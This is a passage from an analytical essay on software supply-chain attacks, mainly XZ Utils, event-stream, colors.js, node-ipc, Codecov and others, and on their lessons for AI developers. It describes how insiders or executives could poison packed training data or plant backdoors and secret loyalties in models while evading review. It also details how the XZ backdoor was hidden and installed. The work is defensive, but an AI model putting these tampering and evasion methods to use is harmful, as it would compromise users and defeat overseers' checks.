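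The signed statement should cover every file that affects the model's behaviour, including its configuration and its tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes. Otherwise an attacker could change one of those files without touching the weights, much as the 3CX attackers hid their payload in the unsigned part of a Microsoft library.

The evaluators and the release team should also hold separate keys, and the servers should require both signatures. A thief with only the release key, or a release engineer who misused the signing service, could then sign a swapped model but could not produce an evaluation statement for it. An executive who could order both teams to sign might still get around the rule. Both teams could also sign, in good faith, a checkpoint with a backdoor that the evaluators had missed, much as Piriform probably did with CCleaner.

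## XZ Utils: a release file that differed from the public repository

In February 2024, an account called Jia Tan published a new version of XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The release archive, which many Linux distributions build from, contained an altered build script that was not in the project's public repository. During the build, the script planted a backdoor that on some systems let the attacker run commands without logging in. The archive's signature was valid and did not require a stolen key, because Jia Tan was one of the project's maintainers and was authorized to sign releases.

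### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, mostly alone and without pay. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox (2024) used emails and commits (recorded changes to the repository) to reconstruct how Collin came to share that job.

Jia Tan's first patch, on 29 October 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they still look harmless. In April 2022, somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been accepted. "Patches spend years on this mailing list," Kumar wrote, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

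The emails then got harsher. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that XZ Utils was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens answered, "I am sorry about your mental health issues", then suggested that Collin hand part of the work to somebody else. Eight days later Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

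By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release. The attack began on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the Jia Tan account's whole record and counted only eight malicious commits. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were documentation and translations, which keep a contributor visible without attracting much scrutiny. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code, and did both reasonably well. Przymus and Durieux point to some warning signs, such as how much time Jia Tan put in, but concede that a keen and skilled volunteer would often look the same.

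### Who was behind the account

Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, a statement by Collin, confirms that the Jia Tan account created and signed both malicious archives, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Freund (2024), whose message *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* made the attack public, thought Jia Tan was more likely to be responsible than to be an honest contributor whose computer had been taken over, because Jia Tan had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for problems that the backdoor was causing.

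The rest is inference. Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving up control, because their email addresses don't appear anywhere else online, even in data breaches. Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. Hans Jansen's role is harder to judge. That account was used in June 2023 to contribute a change that the backdoor later needed, and in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. But the change could have been an innocent speed improvement, as Cox acknowledges, and ordinary users also ask distributions for newer versions.

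None of this establishes who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) speculate in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was responsible, because the attack was so long and complex. That is a reasonable guess about resources, but it doesn't identify a country. People also looked for clues in the time zones recorded with the commits, but Collin's review notes on Tukaani give more ordinary explanations, such as a Git command that resets the dates.

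### From a test file to the login service

A compression library needs test files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input. According to a note in the XZ repository, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of these files by hand and there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves".

On 23 February, Jia Tan added several more test files. Two contained the backdoor and the scripts for installing it, compressed and scrambled to pass as test data. Anyone could download these files from the repository, but a reviewer who opened them would have found nothing readable. According to Freund, no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

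The next day Jia Tan published 5.6.0, whose release archive contained an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, normally a harmless helper script that the GNU project supplies to other developers. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), also by Cox, compares this copy with the original. The attacker had raised the version number, updated the copyright year and added obscure lines that Cox thought fairly plausible, in case anyone checked. Bachmeyer (2024) pointed out on a GNU mailing list that Jia Tan had added the script's name to Git's ignore list nine days before the release, which helped keep the script out of the repository.

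When someone built XZ Utils from the archive, the altered script ran during configuration, the stage that inspects the computer and writes the instructions for compiling. It extracted a second script from one of the test files, and that script extracted a third from the other. The third script checked whether the build was a suitable target and, if so, changed those instructions. During compilation, the changed instructions extracted ready-made machine code from a test file and linked it into liblzma, the library that other programs use for XZ compression.

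The target had to be a 64-bit Linux system with a particular compiler, and the build had to produce a package for Debian or for a distribution that uses the RPM format, such as Fedora. Somebody who compiled the same archive by hand would therefore have got a library without the malicious code. Freund suspected that the packaging condition was meant to hinder investigators.

The attacker targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to notify systemd, which starts and stops services, and the systemd library loaded liblzma. When the login service started, the backdoor used ifunc, a feature that Jansen's change had introduced, to run early and replace a function that checks login keys. The replacement ran any command sent by the holder of the attacker's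 private key.

### Why the extra file raised no alarm

Release archives are older than Git, and many projects still prepare them by hand. XZ Utils uses Autoconf, a tool that generates a long configuration script from a short description. Developers usually leave the generated script and its helper files out of the repository because anyone with Autoconf can recreate them, but include them in the archive so that users don't need Autoconf. They often add manuals and version information to the archive too. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto), an audit by the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen, found many pregenerated configuration files in XZ's archive, so another helper script was not unusual.

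Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on. Only ten used the archive that GitHub generates automatically from the repository. The researchers could not trace the origin of nine, and the others used separately prepared archives or a different distribution channel.

The usual advice to prefer signed files may have made things worse. Jia Tan signed the release file that contained the backdoor, while GitHub's automatic archives have no developer signature, so a distributor who followed the advice would have chosen the file with the backdoor.

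### How Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, noticed that remote logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time. He timed a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. The delay came mostly from the backdoor searching tables of function names in memory. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund, who stressed that he was not a security researcher, at first assumed that somebody had compromised Debian's package rather than XZ itself.

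Others had seen some of the same symptoms when Valgrind errors turned up in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, then quietly made the real one the next day by replacing the two test files. In the commit message, Jia Tan wrote that the original files had been randomly generated and that the new ones used a fixed seed to make them easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1, released the same day, could also look for further scripts in any test files added later, so the attacker would not have needed another excuse to replace old ones.

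Freund alerted Debian on 28 March and the public the next day, 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the backdoored versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development branch and the Fedora 40 beta. Freund described the spread as "mostly in pre-release versions", and Przymus and Durieux knew of no case of anyone using the backdoor. According to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*, researchers found the backdoor in August 2025 in a dozen old Debian system images still available for download, which Debian had declined to remove because it regarded them as historical.

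### Comparing the archive with the repository

Comparing the release archive with the public repository would have turned up build-to-host.m4, along with all the legitimate generated files. Malka (2025) argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that a simple comparison doesn't work in practice because these generated files would make too many legitimate archives fail.

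A project can solve this by making its archive reproducible, as PostgreSQL has done, so that anyone can generate it from the repository and get the same bytes. If XZ had done the same, a distributor could have regenerated the archive and found that only the published copy contained the altered script. But each project has to adopt the practice itself, and by 2024 Jia Tan was making XZ's releases. Bachmeyer adds that maintainers can check one another's archives only if the project has several active maintainers.

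Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposes a check that distributors can run without the project's help. The distributor builds the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then compares the resulting libraries. Extra manuals and ordinary configuration files should not affect the result.

NixOS needs XZ very early in its build process, to unpack the source code of other programs. Building XZ from the repository requires Autoconf, but building Autoconf requires XZ, so NixOS has to start with the release archive. Malka suggested building XZ again from the repository once Autoconf was available.

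In a test on the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical. The malicious script continued only if the build appeared to be for a Debian or RPM package, and NixOS uses neither format. When Malka set a variable to make the build look like an RPM package, the libraries differed, with one at 258 kilobytes and the other at 210. Malka acknowledges in a footnote that the post's title is "a little bit catchy" and that the unmodified NixOS build would not have revealed the backdoor.

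Debian and Fedora builds met the script's conditions, so the comparison should still have exposed the backdoor there, provided those builds were repeatable. XZ seems well suited to the check. Malka sampled 17 revisions of the NixOS package collection from 2017 to 2023, and rebuilding XZ gave identical results in every one.

Rebuilding from the archive alone would not have exposed the backdoor. A reproducible build gives the same output whenever somebody repeats it with the same inputs, and those inputs included the altered script and the two test files. Ten independent rebuilders using Debian's packaging process would have run the same script, linked in the same machine code and published matching hashes. Bachmeyer made this point about Guix, a distribution that lets users check its programs against their own builds. Guix's build and the user's build start from the same archive, so they match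 even though both contain the backdoor. Nobody had tampered with the build server, and a match would have been good evidence of that.

### Building directly from the repository

Arch Linux switched to building XZ from Git on the day Freund reported the backdoor. If Debian and Fedora had been building from Git in February, the backdoor would have stayed dormant. Collin says the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which never entered the repository.

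Debian has since made this easier with a service called tag2upload. A packager approves a version in Git by signing it, and the service turns that version into a package. Whitton (2026), who helped design the service, dates its launch to February 2026, and LWN's *Debian's tag2upload considered stable* (2026) reports that about 95% of uploads succeed.

Debian's tag2upload service guarantees only that a package matches the packager's own Git repository. If the packager filled that repository from a release archive, it could contain the same malicious script. When a participant in Debian's 2024 mailing-list debate asked what tag2upload had to do with XZ, the reply held only if packagers based their work on the original project's Git history.

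Jia Tan could also have committed the altered script openly, and might well have met no objection. On 28 February the account added a small syntax error that sabotaged the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. The check then failed every time, so XZ was built without that protection. Git lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the mistake. The error stayed in the public repository for a month. Building from the repository at least forces an attacker to leave the evidence where other people can find it, with a date and an account name.

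### Banning opaque files

A ban on binary files would have removed the hiding place, but XZ needs damaged test data. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects store the commands that generate test files and run those commands during testing. That rule would have caused Jia Tan some trouble on 9 March. Jia Tan wrote in the commit message that a generator with a fixed seed had produced the new files, and a reviewer could have asked for the generator.

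The project could also keep its test files but stop the compiler from reading them. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) present Foreman, a 177-line program that records which files each stage of a build opens. They set a rule that compilation should not open XZ's test files, then ran the malicious build. Foreman gave two warnings, which listed only the two malicious files.

It's a neat result, but the researchers chose the rule knowing where the backdoor was. They also left out the configuration stage, where the attack began, because XZ's configuration legitimately reads test files and would have set off dozens of false alarms. The prototype reports a violation only after the build stage has run, so a developer would have to act on the warning before the release.

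AI reviewers can make sense of some files that people can't. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 summarised the differences between a clean version of liblzma and the backdoored one, and correctly judged them malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the changes benign from its own summaries, though GPT-5 could tell from the same summaries that they were malicious. The models may have read about this attack in training, so this isn't a clean test of whether they would have caught it in February 2024. Newer models are considerably more capable.

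A backdoor like this is harder to detect with automated testing. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) present Lily, a tool that runs old and new versions of a program on generated inputs and flags unfamiliar behaviour. Lily caught backdoors in 90% of trials on individual commits and 83% on releases. XZ is not among the real attacks they say Lily would have prevented. The XZ backdoor activated only inside the login service and accepted commands only from the holder of a private key, so generated inputs would have had essentially no chance of making it run a command.

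### Requiring a second maintainer's approval

GitHub lets a project require a second person to approve each change. At XZ that person would have been Collin, who was short of time and had good reason to trust Jia Tan. He might well have approved a few new test files with a sensible description. He would not have been asked to approve build-to-host.m4, because Jia Tan added it to the archive outside the repository. To catch it, Collin would have had to generate the archive himself and compare it with Jia Tan's copy before either of them signed.

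Approval rules also tend to count accounts, and one person can run several. Hans Jansen submitted the ifunc change, Collin, the honest maintainer, reworked part of it, and Jia Tan merged it. The Jansen and Tan accounts may both have belonged to the attacker.

Jia Tan's trusted role in XZ also helped get a change accepted in another project. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source software, to turn off ifunc when testing XZ. An automated check labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a recognised contact for XZ, and Google soon accepted it. The request had legitimate technical reasons, but it also kept ifunc, which the backdoor needed, out of Google's tests.

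Lins and colleagues suggest verifying the legal identity of anyone who becomes a maintainer. They note that Debian's package maintainers already check one another's identity documents in person. Identity checks would make fake accounts harder to create, but an attacker could still steal an identity or bribe its owner.

### Data and weights that nobody has read

An AI developer has an advantage over XZ because it knows who its employees are, and an attacker like Jia Tan would have to pass a job interview. But this does little to stop an employee who behaves well for two years before doing harm. Lins and colleagues consider employment contracts a fairly weak deterrent because a careful attacker will make every harmful act look like a mistake. Przymus and Durieux also warn that language models could make it easier to build a believable record of contributions. An AI agent working inside a company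 could similarly earn trust by doing thousands of routine tasks well.

Code review at an AI company covers the part of the system that people can read. Two engineers might approve a one-line change that adds a dataset to the training mix after reading the line and perhaps a few dozen of the dataset's ten million examples. If the change loads an existing checkpoint instead, they can check where the checkpoint came from and test how it behaves, but they don't read the weights.

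Packed training data resembles XZ's release archive. Before training, software typically filters the approved documents, converts them into tokens, shuffles them and packs them into large binary files. Because the packed files never look like the originals, nobody is alarmed when they differ. An insider can add a few hundred documents at this stage without changing the approved dataset. Language models can inspect far more text than people can, and one identified poisoned conversations in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, but the developer has to have them inspect the packed data rather than the originals.

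Preparing the data twice and comparing the results, as SolarWinds does with its builds, could expose such an addition if the software shuffles and packs the data the same way each time. The second run also has to start from the approved documents, because repacking a collection that already contains the insider's additions would produce a match, as would rebuilding XZ from the poisoned archive.

Foreman's approach is less useful for AI training. XZ's compiler had no reason to read test files, so any access was suspicious, whereas a training job is supposed to read its data and change the weights in response. A poisoned document can therefore affect the model without a hidden script to extract it. File permissions can block the job from accessing unapproved datasets and checkpoints, but they can't separate a harmful document from the harmless ones in the same approved file.

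For opaque generated files, the developer can apply the rule that Lins and colleagues proposed for test data and keep everything another team would need to reproduce them. This is practical for a synthetic dataset if the developer saves the generating model, the prompts and the random seeds, and if the software gives repeatable output. Reproducing a large checkpoint, however, would require repeating the entire training run.

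## event-stream, colors.js and node-ipc: harmful releases by people with the right to publish

Jia Tan had to hide the XZ backdoor from an honest co-maintainer. In three earlier incidents, whoever released the harmful code had full control of the package and only had to worry about its users. All three happened on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. A typical JavaScript program installs hundreds of npm packages, many only because other packages need them, and its developers rarely know who maintains them all.

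### event-stream: publishing rights given to a stranger

Dominic Tarr released the first version of event-stream, a set of tools for handling streams of data, in 2011. By 2018 Tarr owned more than 400 packages and had lost interest in this one, but 3,931 other packages still depended on it, according to the security company Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018). That summer Tarr gave full publishing rights to a user called right9ctrl, who had offered to help. Tarr's *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018) says that "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package" and that sharing rights in this way had been widespread since npm's early days.

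After a few harmless improvements, right9ctrl added a dependency called flatmap-stream on 9 September. The version added was also harmless, but event-stream's settings accepted any compatible later version. On 5 October a malicious version of flatmap-stream appeared, and npm began installing it along with event-stream 3.3.6. By then right9ctrl had released event-stream 4.0.0 without the dependency, so anyone who read the newest code would have found nothing wrong. Many projects took updates only within version 3, so they still received the dependency.

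The attacker had encrypted the malicious code, using the target program's one-line description as the key. The code could therefore be decrypted only inside Copay, whose description was "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet". *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when Copay's developers built a release, the code inserted itself into a barcode library that the wallet also used. It then restored the library's original contents and timestamps, much as SUNSPOT hid its changes at SolarWinds about 16 months later. The finished wallet sent the attacker the private keys of accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay first said that it had released no affected versions, then confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018).

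The attacker had used an outdated encryption function, which made a popular development tool called nodemon print an unexpected warning. A developer reported the warning on 29 October without knowing the cause. On 20 November, 46 days after the malicious release, a user called FallingSnow worked out that it came from an attack. Tarr could not withdraw the malicious version because he had given up the right to publish. On 26 November, after about 8 million downloads, npm removed it and took over event-stream. Microsoft announced in *Blocking malicious event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* (2018) that it had blocked the harmful packages in its own development service.

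### colors.js and faker.js: an author's protest

Marak Squires maintained colors, which adds colour to text in a terminal, and faker, which generates realistic fake data for testing. BleepingComputer put weekly downloads at over 20 million for colors and 2.8 million for faker. Squires resented doing unpaid work and had failed to make money from faker, as Maury (2022) reported in *Open Source Sabotage Incident Hits Software Supply Chain*.

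Squires deleted faker on 4 January 2022. Between 7 and 9 January, Squires published three versions of colors with an endless loop that printed gibberish and stalled any program that loaded it, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *Infinite loop causing Denial of Service in colors* (2022). Anyone who ran an affected program could see the effect immediately. BleepingComputer's *Dev corrupts NPM libs 'colors' and 'faker' breaking thousands of apps* reported that users initially suspected somebody had hijacked the packages.

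Gizmodo quoted a tweet from 6 January in which Squires complained that npm had restored an earlier version of faker and that GitHub, which hosted the source code, had suspended Squires's access. Whatever the suspension covered, Squires still published the broken versions of colors over the next three days. Those versions later disappeared from npm, according to the software company Revenera.

Meanwhile, engineers who used faker made a fork, an independent continuation of the project. They republished every earlier version under a new name and had eight maintainers by 14 January, according to Faker (2022), the new team's announcement. They let Squires and another former maintainer keep the $11,652.69 that people had already donated.

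### node-ipc: files overwritten by country

Brandon Nozaki Miller maintained node-ipc, which lets programs exchange messages and had about a million downloads a week. On 7 March 2022, 11 days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Miller released a version that looked up each computer's approximate location from its internet address. If the location was in Russia or Belarus, it replaced the contents of the computer's files with a heart emoji. The code, which Snyk's *Alert* (2022) reproduces, went ahead at random only about three times in eight, so even a developer in Moscow who tried it once would probably have seen nothing.

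Miller released a nearly identical version ten hours later, perhaps to trigger automatic updates, and removed the destructive code about five hours after that. Snyk suspected that a complaint on GitHub had prompted the removal. Snyk found public reports from people whose systems the code had affected.

Miller then switched to a milder protest, a package called peacenotwar that left a message about the war on the user's desktop. On 15 March Miller added it to the stable series of node-ipc, and it reached users of the web framework Vue.js and the game engine Unity. Both projects issued fixes, and Snyk advised developers to avoid node-ipc or pin it to an older version. Miller described peacenotwar as an example of "why controlling your node modules is important".

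### Valid accounts and valid releases

Nobody broke into an account in any of these cases. Tarr had knowingly given right9ctrl the right to publish event-stream, and Squires and Miller already had the right to publish their own packages. npm's access controls worked as intended when they accepted these releases. If the publishers had signed the releases, the signatures would have been genuine too.

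A few weeks after the colors sabotage, npm began requiring a second login factor from the maintainers of its 100 most popular packages, according to CNCF TAG Security's *npm Libraries ‘colors’ and ‘faker’ Sabotaged in Protest by their Maintainer*. This helps protect against account theft, which remains a threat. When a version of the jscrambler package that stole cloud credentials appeared in July 2026, SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) described compromised accounts and build pipelines as a recurring risk on npm. But a second factor would not have stopped Squires, because he was the legitimate maintainer of colors and would have passed the check.

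### What would have helped

Comparing the source code with the published package would have exposed the event-stream attack. The files on GitHub looked innocent because the attacker had added the malicious code only to a minified copy, with comments and spaces stripped out, in the npm package. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* notes that npm did not require a package to match its repository. SLSA lists event-stream among the attacks that its provenance records would have revealed, provided that every dependency had them. As with XZ, the attacker could have put the code in the repository instead, and probably few people were reading the repository of a two-month-old package. The comparison would have missed the colors sabotage, because Squires pushed the same change to both GitHub and npm.

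A second person's approval would probably have stopped the harmful releases of colors and node-ipc, since any programmer asked to approve those changes should have objected. It might not have stopped the one in event-stream, because the reviewer would have seen a harmless new dependency, and the malicious version arrived a month later in a separate package. For the approval rule to be useful, npm would have to enforce it and prevent a lead maintainer from removing the approver. An advisory on colors, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Infinite Loop in colors.js*, notes that somebody appeared to have revoked the other maintainers' controls so that they could not fix the package.

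Many projects, however, have no second maintainer who could approve a release. In mid-2026 the *colors* page in DepScope's index of npm packages still listed a single maintainer for the package, which had almost 27 million weekly downloads. A good share of the most widely used open-source packages have no active maintainer, according to Third Bit's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*. If npm required two approvals for every release, lone maintainers could not publish security fixes. Some would recruit the first volunteer who offered, which is how an attacker gained control of event-stream. Tarr proposed that users pay maintainers or share the work, and either would at least make a competent second reviewer easier to find.

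Users can also protect themselves without the maintainer's cooperation by changing when they accept new versions. For a new installation, npm by default fetches the newest version of each dependency that the settings allow. Cox, who later reconstructed the XZ attack, called this a "misfeature" in research!rsc's *What NPM Should Do Today To Stop A New Colors Attack Tomorrow* (2022). npm delivered the broken version of colors to people using tools that depended on it before the tools' developers had tested it. Cox wanted npm to install the versions that each tool's developers had tested, or the closest possible versions. The programming language Go already works roughly this way. Cox compared this with a change to Google's central internet address records, which engineers applied to four servers one at a time over 24 hours.

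Waiting a week before accepting any new version would have avoided the destructive node-ipc releases, which lasted about 15 hours, and the sabotaged release of colors.js. A week would not have been long enough for event-stream. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes and relies on somebody else to install the new version and notice a problem.

Arvanitis and colleagues think that pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version, would have delayed the event-stream attack but probably not stopped it, because Copay's developers could still have updated by hand. They are more hopeful about restricting what each package may do. Flatmap-stream had no reason to access files, so a tight limit on its permissions would likely have blocked the attack.

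Forking worked well for faker. A fork restores a usable program and takes control away from the author, but it could not have undone the theft of a Copay key or recovered a file that node-ipc had overwritten. Users also have to learn that the fork exists and switch to it.

### Whether authors may spoil their own work

Sonatype's *npm Libraries 'colors' and 'faker' Sabotaged in Protest by Their Maintainer* reports that many developers disapproved of the colors sabotage, but many others took Squires's side. His supporters had a reasonable point about money, since large companies built products on unpaid work. Nearly every open-source licence also warns that the code comes without a warranty. Tarr similarly complained that the owner of a popular package gets no benefit from owning it but keeps the responsibility.

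In the comments on LWN's *Dev corrupts NPM libs 'colors' and 'faker' breaking thousands of apps* (2022), one reader argued that the key point was that Squires had acted intentionally. Another sympathised with exhausted maintainers but preferred "the civilized solution" of handing unwanted projects to new maintainers, which is what Tarr had done with event-stream.

It seems more useful to separate stopping work from publishing something harmful. An author who stops work leaves users with the last working version, which they can keep, fork or replace. Squires and Miller instead released harmful code through the update system, which people had connected to their computers because they expected improvements. Miller's cause had wide support, including from Snyk, but Snyk still treated his release as a security vulnerability. His code selected victims by location, regardless of their views on the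 war.

npm's decision to restore faker is harder to judge, because it overrode the author's wish to withdraw the package. The licence allowed other people to keep distributing the code, and npm had an interest in not letting one person break thousands of programs. The same power would be less welcome if a registry used it against an author who wanted to withdraw a dangerous version.

### When the insider runs the AI developer

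AI developers are also exposed to harmful packages, because their engineers install them. In 2026 a compromise of the TanStack packages on npm affected two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed some credentials from internal code repositories, according to IAPP's *The OpenAI TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier*. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had altered its published software.

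A harder case is an AI company whose leaders do the tampering. SLSA leaves malicious producers out of scope, and most defences built since SolarWinds assume that somebody in charge wants the approved product to reach the public unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for this reason. Senior leaders can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the reviews that might expose them. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to be strongest if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because a model secretly loyal to the company's chief executive could then be very valuable.

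Such an executive would not need to swap the model. They could have a confidential dataset added to post-training, describe it as work for an important customer and press the reviewers to hurry. The resulting checkpoint would be official, as the broken release of colors.js was.

A company has checks that a lone maintainer lacks. Executives rarely train models themselves, so an executive who wanted to tamper with one would need engineers to prepare the data and run the training, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to have to authorize each deployment, and they want logs of who approved it, what testing was done and how the model is supposed to behave. Tampering could also bring criminal charges, although they believe nobody has yet tested the main US computer-crime law against employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

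These checks work only if the executive cannot dismiss the people who carry them out, as somebody apparently removed the other maintainers of colors. A developer could require one of the approvals to come from a board committee or an outside auditor, which would also keep a copy of the log. That would still be far from a guarantee, since Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, all had boards and large staffs. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because the company itself sold diesel cars that cheated on emissions tests. AI developers also want to automate much of their own research, which would leave fewer employees in a position to object.

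Junior staff also warrant scrutiny. Banerjee and Aarne point out that engineers who handle training data and weights every day attract much less notice than an executive making an unusual request.

Outsiders have fewer options with a closed model than they had with these packages. FallingSnow could read flatmap-stream's code, and users of colors could go back to version 1.4.0. Customers of a closed model have no copy to examine or restore. If the developer offers an older version, customers have to trust the developer to serve it unchanged. They can test the model with prompts, but that is unlikely to uncover a backdoor. If the developer released the weights openly, customers could keep an old version and run it themselves, though they still could not read the weights as FallingSnow read the package.

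Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and have staff use each system to check the others' work. An executive at one company could not easily corrupt a rival's model as well, but the checks would expose a backdoor only if staff happened to ask a question that triggered it.

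## Codecov and Linux Mint: files replaced at the point of download

An attacker with no access to a project's source code or build system can still change what its users download. In February 2016, intruders changed download links on the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system. In 2021, another attacker altered a Codecov script in the cloud storage from which customers downloaded it. In both cases the genuine files still existed elsewhere, so anyone who compared a download with the original could have spotted the change.

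### Linux Mint's download links

The intruders made a backdoored version of Linux Mint's system image, the file people use to install the operating system, and changed the project's website to point to it. Security Affairs dates the attack to Saturday 20 February, and the project's head, Clement Lefebvre, announced it within about a day.

Trend Micro's *Linux Mint Website Hacked; ISO Downloads Replaced with a Backdoor* describes a backdoor that connected to a chat server and waited for commands. CNCF's *Hacked Linux Mint* reports hundreds of downloads and notes that the attackers did not get the developers' keys. As far as the project knew, they had altered only the Cinnamon edition of version 17.3. People who used a direct link or a torrent (a download assembled from other users' copies) got the genuine image, because the attackers had changed the web page, not the file it normally linked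 to.

Lefebvre's notice, which Bristol Wireless' *Linux Mint security advisory* reproduces, told users to check their image's hash. This was sound advice once the project had regained control of its website, but during the attack, anyone who could change the download link could probably also have changed a hash beside it.

### Codecov's upload script

Whenever Codecov's customers tested their software, they ran a script called the Bash Uploader to send the results to Codecov. Many set up their systems to download the current script and run it immediately, without keeping or examining a copy.

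Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the attack to a Docker image, a package built in layers that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Codecov had left a storage key in an intermediate layer of the image, which anyone could download, and the attacker used the key to alter the script in Google's cloud storage.

The altered script collected customers' environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys for other services, and the addresses of their code repositories. According to *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the tampering began on 31 January 2021. Codecov learned of it 60 days later, on 1 April, and told affected customers on 15 April. *Codecov Ditches Bash Uploader for a NodeJS Executable* mentions reports that the breach had affected hundreds of networks.

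A customer discovered the attack by noticing that the script's hash did not match the one Codecov had published on GitHub. Any customer could have done the same on the first day of the attack. Codecov conceded that it had never properly documented how to make this comparison, so perhaps few people tried.

### Where to keep the expected hash

A checksum on the download page mainly detects accidental errors, such as an interrupted download. It can also expose a tampered mirror if the user gets the checksum from the original site. It offers little protection if the attacker controls the page, since they can publish a checksum that matches their own file.

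Codecov's customer caught the change because the script's hash was stored separately on GitHub. The stolen key gave access to Codecov's Google storage but not to its GitHub account. A month later, *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) gave customers a way to automate the check, using the script from codecov.io and the expected hashes from GitHub. To get an altered script past this check, an attacker would also have to change the hashes on GitHub. However, the procedure reads the version number from the downloaded script, so an attacker could still serve an old, genuine version with a known flaw.

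Customers can also pin the hash, which means keeping the expected hash on their own systems, where an attacker who has compromised the supplier cannot change it. But if they record the hash from a file that has already been altered, they will pin the attacker's version. It is safer to take the hash from a copy that somebody has examined, or to compare hashes from two separate sources.

A digital signature removes the need for a separate list of hashes if the user already has the right public key, although the ASUS attackers got around signatures too.

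### OVHcloud: five old releases replaced

On 19 October 2026, an attacker used a developer's GitHub account to replace files in five existing releases of OVHcloud's command-line tool, which customers use to manage the French company's cloud services. The new files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys from the user's disk. Markovic (2026), in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub*, reports that the attacker never touched the source code or the build system, so customers who compiled the tool themselves were safe.

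The altered files were available from 14:47 to 16:21 French time. OVHcloud learned of them from a customer. According to *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (Bisi, 2026), the customer had pinned the tool's hash in an automated build. The hash had changed, although the version number had not. Bisi points out that the project's own checksum file would have been less useful, since the attacker could have replaced that too.

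The customer asked OVHcloud to make release files impossible to change and to publish a new version whenever it needed a new build (quoted in Targett, 2026, *OVHCloud repository hacked*). GitHub already had an option to lock release files, but OVHcloud had not switched it on before the attack and has since done so. The option would have stopped this attack, though an attacker with the same account might still have been able to publish a malicious new version.

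Before the OVHcloud attack, the same method was used in 2026 against the game-console emulator Cemu. In May, Datadog Security Labs found that somebody had replaced two of Cemu's release files through a user's account, without running the project's release process.

### AOMEI and cPGuard: updates altered for minutes

AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program, regularly checks its maker's servers for updates. Attackers changed two text files on those servers so that the program downloaded and ran a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Attackers Tampered with AOMEI Backupper's Update Servers for Minutes* (2026) lists three confirmed periods of tampering: ten minutes on 28 May, six on 16 July and five on 20 July. Google's investigators disclosed the campaign in October along with researchers at the software company ManageEngine. Google's investigators thought there had probably been other periods.

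One of the text files was unsigned and gave both the location of the update and the checksum for verifying it, so the program checked its download against a value that the attackers could set. The program also used an encrypted connection, which protects a file on its way from the server but doesn't help if the file on the server is already malicious. Google found affected organizations in 11 countries and expected that there were more victims than it could see.

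On 2 November, an attacker took five minutes to upload eight fake versions of cPGuard, a security product for web-hosting servers, to the update storage of its maker, OPSShield. Over the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 customers' servers installed the fake update and ran it with full administrator rights (Zorz, 2026, *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*). The update collected password hashes and login keys. OPSShield said early on that the update had sent these to the company's own licensing server, where the attacker could fetch them later. Security software that looks for connections to unfamiliar addresses might well have ignored that traffic.

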